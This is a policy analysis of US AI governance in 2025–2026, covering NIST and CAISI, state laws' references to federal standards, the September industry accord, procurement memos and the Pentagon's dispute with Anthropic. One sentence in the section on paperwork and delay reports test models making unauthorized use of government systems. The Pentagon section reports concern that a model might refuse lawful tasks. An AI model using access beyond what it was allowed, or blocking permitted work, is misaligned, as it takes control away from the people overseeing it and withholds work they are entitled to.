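The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023 to test advanced models, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to early testing in August 2024. No statute created the institute, so the Commerce Secretary could change it without asking Congress. In June 2025 Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

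CAISI continued to test models. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, describes voluntary agreements under which the centre evaluates major developers' models before release, mostly for risks related to hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The centre also began examining the weaknesses of Chinese models, and in September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's. Staff turnover probably did more damage than the change of name. The institute's first director left in February 2025, and NIST dismissed about 70 probationary employees around the same time. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall, a later director, resigned in July 2026 after three months in office, and that NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

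By October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, and that the administration planned to move three of its senior staff to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might get test results to decision-makers faster, but the people who judge the models would then work for the president's advisers.

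The AI Risk Management Framework has changed less than the centre. A 2020 statute requires NIST to produce it, which makes it awkward to abandon but leaves the content to the agency. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. More than a year later, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) was still on NIST's website with a notice that a revision was in progress.

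NIST has meanwhile kept working on security. In July 2026 it launched a programme that grades models on data it keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), and in November it published a draft guide to attacks on AI agents, open for comment until December 18 (NIST, 2026). Federal hostility has so far targeted particular subjects, and the technical staff seem fairly free to work on others.

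The June 2026 order moved the most sensitive judgments to other agencies. It gave Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are advanced enough to count. Ropes & Gray notes that developers may therefore not know in advance whether their model meets the threshold, and that the public has no chance to comment on it. On September 9, advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework for these reviews (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

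If the government loses interest in a classified standard, nobody outside government can take it over, cite it in a state statute or show it to a jury. There are still good reasons to classify a test of a model's hacking ability, because publishing it could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it.

### Fixed and moving references

A state law that relies on a federal standard can cite either a fixed version or the latest one, and citing the latest lets the federal agency change the law's content. Suppose a state gives companies a defence if they follow version 1.0 of NIST's framework, which lists "fair with harmful bias managed" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. If NIST deletes that line in 2027, a company still has to check for bias to use the defence. If the law refers to "the latest version" instead, the company can stop checking as soon as NIST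 publishes the revision, without a vote in the state legislature.

| State law | What it refers to | Effect of a federal rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | The most recent version of NIST's generative AI guide, or another recognized framework | Applies at once |
| Montana's 2025 law on AI in critical infrastructure | The latest version of NIST's framework, ISO's standard or another recognized one | Applies at once, though operators only have to consider it |
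| Colorado's original AI Act, replaced before it took effect | The latest version of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001, or another one at least as strict as the act | Would have applied at once |
| Tennessee's privacy act | Version 1.0 of NIST's privacy framework, then each revision within two years | Applies after a delay |
| California SB 53 | No named standard; developers explain how they use national and international ones | None directly |

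None of these laws is tied to a single edition of a standard. Legislators have a practical reason to avoid fixed references, which become outdated. Federal agencies may cite only fixed editions in their own regulations, and some workplace safety rules still cite standards from the 1960s. An AI standard would become outdated much sooner.

The Texas wording matters because NIST's generative AI guide lists twelve risks, and three of them (harmful bias, information integrity and environmental impacts) match subjects the White House wants removed from the main framework. If NIST also cuts them from the guide, a company in Texas could ignore all three and keep its defence. This would have little practical effect on the Texas act, which bans only intentional misuse. It would have weakened a law like Colorado's original act much more, because that act covered unintended discrimination.

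The phrase "or another recognized framework" protects companies if NIST withdraws its text, or reissues it as a super intelligence framework and creates a dispute over whether the document named in the statute still exists. It protects the public less, because a company can choose the least demanding framework. Colorado's drafters saw this problem and accepted only alternatives at least as strict as the act.

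SB 53 has the best mechanism of the group. California's emergency services office may let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict, and the office must withdraw permission if that changes. Companies file one set of reports, and the state keeps control of the minimum requirements. Another option is for a law to cite the edition of a standard in force on a given date and let a state official adopt later editions. That could also avoid a constitutional objection, because courts in some states don't let legislators adopt federal text before it is written.

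### European standards and American companies

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the European Commission requested and then accepted, is legally presumed to have met the duty that standard covers. This presumption is close to a safe harbor, so the standards are valuable to any company that sells in Europe.

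The technical standards for the EU AI Act are badly late. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures to speed up the drafting, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The first of them, on quality management, went out for public comment only that month. The Commission then proposed to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems, due to start in August 2026, largely because companies had no standards to follow. Parliament and the member states both backed new dates of December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

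Once the duties apply, an American firm that sells hiring software in Germany will have to meet them whoever is president. Whether Americans benefit depends on how the firm builds its product. Most developers train one model for the whole world, so a test done for the EU also covers users in Ohio, but a bias check on a German customer's own applicant data does nothing for applicants there. Companies can also keep products out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models.

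Developers of general-purpose models have a separate code of practice to follow until standards are ready. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Washington also has some influence here. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, but the EU's delays have had more to do with its own late paperwork and complaints from European industry.

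### The September accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29 is the administration's alternative to regulation. The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) promised to monitor their models, maintain internal controls, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee read the results. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

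The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company agreed to form a safety team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31. The auditors' findings have no deadline. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January.

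The new dates did not make the accord enforceable. On the day of the signing, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors and left out the FTC, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Yet the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, attended the December meeting.

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests one way the accord could gain legal force. A company that publicly and falsely claims to have an independent auditor may be deceiving its customers. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges over tracking users of Apple's Safari browser, including a charge that it had misstated its compliance with an advertising industry code. State attorneys general could bring similar claims under their UDAP laws, but a violation would be much harder to prove where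 a company had promised only to "aim" to do something.

The record of earlier pledges is mixed. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored them on their public disclosures, and the average company earned about half the available points. Most scored nothing on protecting their models from theft. Public disclosure is an imperfect measure, especially for security, which companies have reason to keep quiet about. Still, the study suggests that companies already inclined to keep such a pledge comply with it most. Rugaber and colleagues likewise report that the signatories of the 2026 accord were already doing some of what it asks or had promised to.

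In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions open. The case for it is that companies can start at once, while Congress has passed nothing. It also gives auditors a reason to develop their methods before a law requires them.

### Who audits the auditors

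The accord's largest gap is that anyone can be the auditor. Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that it sets no auditor qualifications, does not define independence and has no conflict-of-interest rule. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from strict rules on who may do them. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which would also gain, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut.

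Financial auditing is a precedent for the pressure on AI auditors to please the labs they audit. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other work auditors could do for their clients and created a board to inspect auditors. An AI lab's auditor has the same incentive to please its client, but fewer rules limit its conflicts of interest.

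Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit, but the rule has no real enforcement. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell because the law left employers to decide whether it applied to them. The accord's auditors have even less legal backing, because no law requires the companies to publish the auditors' findings.

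### Capture, paperwork and delay

Critics object that companies write the standards that are supposed to restrain them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the 143 members of the European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Taking part requires time and money that most consumer groups lack. Defenders answer that companies know how the systems work, and that a standard doesn't protect anyone if nobody can implement it. That is a fair answer on technical matters, such as how to log an agent's actions, but a much weaker one on how much risk is acceptable, because that isn't an engineering question.

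The complaint about process is harder to answer because ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether a company has procedures for managing risk but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Anthropic had earned its certificate before its test models made unauthorized use of government systems in 2026. Certification does leave records that an attorney general could use. Outside testing also helps. Desai describes a new service from the accountants' professional body and AIUC that combines an audit of a company's controls with AIUC's quarterly tests of the company's AI agents.

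The third complaint is that standards bodies are slow. This is a serious problem for AI, because an ISO standard usually takes about three years to write, and several generations of models can come out in that time. But slowness also makes standards harder to undo. A year after the rewrite was ordered in July 2025, NIST had not published it. A president who wanted to change ISO/IEC 42001 would have to persuade committees from dozens of countries, and would probably leave office before the change was finished.

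## Government purchasing rules

A government can make a company follow a standard by refusing to buy from it otherwise. It doesn't need an AI statute to do this, because any customer can set terms for what it buys. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in 2024 that a White House budget official had called the federal government the largest single buyer in the US economy. Federal agencies committed about $755 billion to contracts in fiscal 2024, though AI was a small part of that. State and local governments together buy more, but through some 90,000 separate bodies, most of them too small to bargain with a large AI company.

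### How a purchasing rule works

Suppose a state benefits agency wants a chatbot to answer applicants' questions. Its call for bids might ask each bidder for test results showing how often the bot gives wrong advice. The contract then makes the winner's answer binding, perhaps by setting a maximum error rate and a deadline for reporting failures. The agency checks compliance through documents, an outside audit or its own tests. If the supplier falls short, the agency can withhold payment, demand a fix or end the contract, and in serious cases bar the company from future bids.

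Under the federal False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government while hiding a breach that matters to payment owes three times the government's loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. A supplier that sent twelve monthly invoices of $100,000 for a chatbot it had falsely certified as tested could owe up to $3.6 million in damages and more than $300,000 in penalties. Whistleblowers can sue in the government's name and keep 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. An employee who knows the tests never took place has a financial reason to report it, even if the agency isn't checking.

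Federal whistleblower suits are vulnerable to a hostile administration. In *Polansky* (2023), the Supreme Court let the Justice Department dismiss such a suit over the whistleblower's objection. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida ruled that these suits are unconstitutional because whistleblowers use executive power without a proper appointment. The Justice Department uses similar reasoning to attack citizen suits. About thirty states have their own false claims acts, and no president can dismiss a case brought under them.

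Purchasing rules bind only companies that want the government's business, and they might not change the products other customers get. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched separate government versions of their chatbots in 2025. A safeguard that an agency pays for may exist only in the government version.

### Three White House memos

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, often by memo. Under Biden, it issued *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* in 2024. Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, replaced that memo in April 2025 with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. That December he added a third memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

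| Contract term | September 2024 | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies can test the system on data the supplier hasn't seen | Required where practicable | Kept | No change |
| No training on non-public government data without consent | Required | Kept | No change |
| Protection against dependence on one supplier | Required | Kept | No change |
| Supplier reports serious incidents, normally within 72 hours | Required where practicable | Dropped | Users can report biased answers |
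| Results of tests for discrimination | Required where appropriate | Dropped | Agencies may ask for tests of political bias |
| Watermarks on realistic AI images, audio and video | Required for general-purpose tools | Dropped | No change |
| Energy and water use | Agencies should consider it | Dropped | No change |
| Preference for American AI | None | Added | Agencies may ask about training done abroad |
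| Truthfulness and ideological neutrality | None | None | Required of language models |

The April 2025 memo kept more of Biden's memo than the change of administration would suggest. Agencies must still be able to test and monitor the AI they buy, and contracts for "high-impact" uses, such as decisions on benefits, must meet the conditions of a companion memo issued the same day. According to National Law Review's summary, those conditions include human oversight, a way for people to appeal, and a duty to stop using systems that don't comply.

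Under the 2024 rules, a contract could not stop an agency from disclosing its test results. The 2025 rules protect only disclosure made "internally", so a supplier may now be able to negotiate a term that keeps the results from the public. A state attorney general or an injured person who wanted those results would then have to get them through a subpoena or a lawsuit.

For most purchases, the 2024 memo covered only tenders issued from March 23, 2025, and Vought rescinded it 11 days later. His replacement applied to tenders issued from the end of September, so for about six months neither memo's terms applied to most new tenders. Contracts for AI that could affect people's rights or safety had to comply from December 2024, so the Biden terms applied to them for slightly longer.

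Vought probably wrote a replacement because Congress had passed the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which requires OMB to provide a way of aligning AI contracts with its guidance and with aims such as privacy. As with the statute behind NIST's risk framework, officials had to keep a document but could change much of its content.

### The "unbiased AI" terms

The December memo carries out Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Language models sold to agencies must be truthful about facts and indicate uncertainty. They must also be neutral, and developers may not intentionally build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

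There is a sensible case for this, because a government that uses a chatbot to answer citizens' questions should want accurate answers, and developers have distorted outputs before. In 2024 Google paused part of Gemini after it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races. The burden on suppliers is also lighter than the order's title suggests. At a minimum, they must provide their usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to complain, and large developers already publish most of that. OMB advised agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

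No agreed test for ideology exists, so whoever holds office can decide what counts. OMB also told agencies to mark the relevant terms as material to payment, and materiality is something a False Claims Act case must prove. In *Escobar* (2016) the Supreme Court ruled that such a label doesn't settle the matter, and that the breach must actually matter to the government's decision to pay. But a supplier facing triple damages may adjust its model to please officials long before any judge considers whether the terms are material.

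The memo lets agencies ask what changes a supplier made to comply with rules from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government", which includes states such as Colorado and California as well as the European Union. A company that adjusts a model to meet a state's discrimination rules might have to report the change to a federal agency that regards it as ideological. The memo doesn't forbid such changes, but it gives suppliers a reason to avoid them.

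So far there is little sign of strict enforcement. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its instructions to contracting officers in May. Unless OMB extends it, the memo expires in December 2027, more than a year before the next president takes office.

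### Green purchasing since 2007

Presidents have been rewriting each other's environmental purchasing rules for nearly twenty years, so a new president might also rewrite the AI memos.

| Executive order | Main terms | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| 13423, George W. Bush, January 2007 | At least 95 percent of electronics to come from EPEAT, a register of greener products | Obama replaced it in March 2015 |
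| 13514, Obama, October 2009 | 95 percent of new contracts to favour efficient or environmentally preferable products | Obama replaced it in March 2015 |
| 13693, Obama, March 2015 | Cut federal greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent by 2025 | Trump revoked it in May 2018 |
| 13834, Trump, May 2018 | Meet the duties already in statutes, with no emissions target | Biden revoked most of it in January 2021 |
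| 14057, Biden, December 2021 | Buy only zero-emission cars by 2027, with net-zero purchasing by 2050 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

These rules sometimes survived a change of party. Obama kept Bush's order for six years and built on it. But since 2015, no order has lasted much more than three years. Biden's target for cars ended two years before its deadline, so carmakers that had planned around it lost the promised demand.

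Rules with a firmer legal basis survived longer. Congress has required agencies to buy recycled products since 1976 and energy-efficient ones since 2005, and no president could revoke those requirements. The EPEAT rule was also in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for contracting officers, and it stayed there throughout Trump's first term even though he revoked the order behind it. Changing that regulation normally takes a public rulemaking. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to cut it down to what statutes or sound purchasing require, and agencies began using the shorter text before any rulemaking finished.

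The AI terms have little of this protection. They rest mainly on memos that the OMB director can replace quickly, and the underlying statute leaves most of their content to OMB.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

All three memos exclude national security systems, so the Pentagon sets its own terms. In 2026 it used them against a supplier's safety limits.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence that followed from the court's opinion:

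- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts.
- On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept. It refused on February 26.
- On March 3 he formally determined that using Claude presented a significant supply chain risk.
- On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

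The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses a tool, rather than the company that sold it. It says commanders cannot plan around software that might refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. Federal law and the Pentagon's own policies already restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons, so in its view the company's extra limits amount to a private veto.

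Anthropic doesn't think current models are reliable enough to select and kill targets without a person. It also argues that the law has not caught up with surveillance, because AI can assemble detailed profiles from data that the government may lawfully buy. Its narrower legal argument is that the 2018 statute the Pentagon used was aimed at suppliers who might sabotage or spy on federal systems, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly in a negotiation.

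Nobody disputes that the Pentagon was free to buy from another company, and it quickly did. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department as the deadline passed, accepting all lawful uses while saying that its contract reflected similar limits. The supply chain label goes further than a lost sale by also stopping defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic told a court in March that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year, many times the value of the contract.

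Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws to label it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, ruling that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The Supreme Court has held since 1996 that the government generally may not end a contract in retaliation for a contractor's speech.

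On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation, 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. The disagreement is largely over how much the 2018 statute covers. The law mentions people who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority did not require hostile intent.

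Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also says he did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided on the request by late November, and the designation remains in effect. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

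The Pentagon's argument is a convincing reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to treat a domestic company like a foreign saboteur. That treatment also looks like selective enforcement, given the San Francisco ruling, though the appeals court accepted the security rationale. Either way, a developer's own usage policy gives weak protection when a very large customer objects to it. Anthropic could afford to refuse, but a start-up that depended on defence work probably could not.

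### The same demand in civilian contracts

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the catalogue that many federal agencies buy from, drafted an AI clause with a similar demand. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the clause would have required suppliers to grant an irrevocable licence to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and would have overridden their safety policies.

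The government backed down on several points after suppliers objected. The June redraft moved away from the sweeping licence (Crowell, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major complaints, including about the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). That phrase is mostly gone from the final text, which requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026).

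The final clause took effect on October 19, and parts of it would be useful to any administration that cares about safety. A supplier must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or increases bias. The supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA also kept the right to suspend a model at any time and to test it for bias, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", a phrase that an official with a grievance could interpret very broadly.

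GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a temporary departure from its regulations that it can rescind without a rulemaking. A formal rule is supposed to follow, but GSA has not announced a date.

### What a state may demand as a buyer

The Supreme Court worked out the market participant exception, which usually spares a state buyer from preemption, in two labour cases.

In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), a Massachusetts agency had to clean up the harbour at an expected cost of $6.1 billion. The agency required every contractor to accept an agreement with the construction unions that ruled out strikes for ten years. Non-union contractors argued that federal labour law preempted the requirement. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because a private owner with a large project and a tight schedule might have wanted the same deal, and the agency had applied it only to that project.

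*Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) limits states' power to regulate companies through purchasing rules. Wisconsin refused for three years to buy from any company that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. The Court called the rule "tantamount to regulation" because Wisconsin was punishing companies for how they treated workers elsewhere, a matter federal law left to a federal agency, rather than trying to get better goods or a more reliable supplier.

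A state may refuse to buy a hiring tool that has not passed a bias audit, because the audit concerns the product the state will use. Its legal position would be weaker if it refused to buy office software from a company because that company's public chatbot had no age checks. Even that refusal would raise a problem under *Gould* only if Congress had passed a law on the subject, and so far it hasn't.

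In 2007 a federal appeals court applied the exception to the Clean Air Act's general ban on state vehicle standards, letting a Southern California air agency require state and local fleets to buy cleaner vehicles. California could therefore choose its own buses without the federal waiver it needed to regulate other people's cars.

Executive Order 14365 directs officials not to propose that Congress override states' freedom to set their own AI purchasing rules, and the FRONTIER Act would also preserve that freedom. But a later Congress could take it away, because the exception that protects it is only a presumption about what Congress intended.

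The exception also does not protect a state against constitutional challenges. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a city's requirement that its contractors give 30 percent of their work to minority-owned businesses. The Justice Department, which used the Equal Protection Clause against Colorado's AI Act, could make a similar argument against a state that bought only tools adjusted to give different groups equal results. A requirement to test for unequal results would be much easier to defend.

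Federal grants are the other weak point. A state that buys software with federal money must follow federal purchasing rules, which until 2024 generally barred it from favouring local bidders. An administration could add AI terms in the same way where the statute behind the grant allowed it, but those terms would not apply to purchases a state made with its own tax revenue.

### State and city rules

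California has done the most. Governor Newsom ordered purchasing guidelines for generative AI in 2023, and since 2024 bidders have had to disclose any generative AI in what they offer. In March 2026 he gave state agencies 120 days to recommend certifications in which suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order also told officials to consider excluding companies that courts had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. This proposed exclusion is the closest to what Wisconsin did in *Gould*, so it is the most likely to be challenged in court.

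The same order lets California make its own judgment about a company that the federal government has labelled a supply chain risk. Anthropic could therefore keep selling to the state even if it loses its case against the Pentagon.

Republican states also use purchasing rules to oversee AI. Texas passed SB 1964 in 2025, which calls for minimum standards for AI that state agencies and local governments buy or use in important decisions. Texas was also the first state to ban the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices, and New York and Virginia followed within two weeks. These bans drew no federal challenge, probably because federal officials shared the states' concern about DeepSeek.

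Cities have less bargaining power, so some share their terms. San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition in late 2023, and several hundred public agencies have since joined. Suppliers fill in the coalition's AI FactSheet to describe how they trained a system, how well it performs and what its known weaknesses are. The coalition also offers a template vendor agreement with contract clauses to go with the FactSheet. A small town can attach both to a tender without hiring a specialist lawyer, and suppliers can reuse a completed FactSheet. There seems to be no published count of how many contracts contain the terms or how often large developers accept them.

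Nari Johnson and colleagues (2025) interviewed employees in seven American cities and found that, in practice, cities often acquire AI without a competitive tender, through small purchases, free trials or updates to software they already use. Clauses in new contracts don't cover AI acquired without one. In 2025 CalMatters reported that California's agencies, required by law to list their high-risk automated systems, had told the state they had none. Yet the prison system scores inmates' risk of reoffending, and the unemployment office had used software that wrongly flagged hundreds of thousands of genuine claims during the pandemic.

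Green purchasing shows that local governments can sometimes change a market through what they buy. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard. Private developers in those cities then used the standard more, partly because local architects and builders had learned how to meet it. If the same happened with AI, the first cities to require audits of the AI they buy would make audits cheaper for everyone else.

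In the summer of 2012 Apple withdrew its computers from EPEAT, a register of environmentally rated electronics, and San Francisco announced that its departments would stop buying Macs. Apple called the withdrawal a mistake and returned within days. The city's orders were a tiny share of Apple's sales, but federal agencies, schools and universities relied on the same register, so Apple risked losing all of these customers at once. Public buyers of AI have no common register yet, so each has to judge a supplier's answers on its own.
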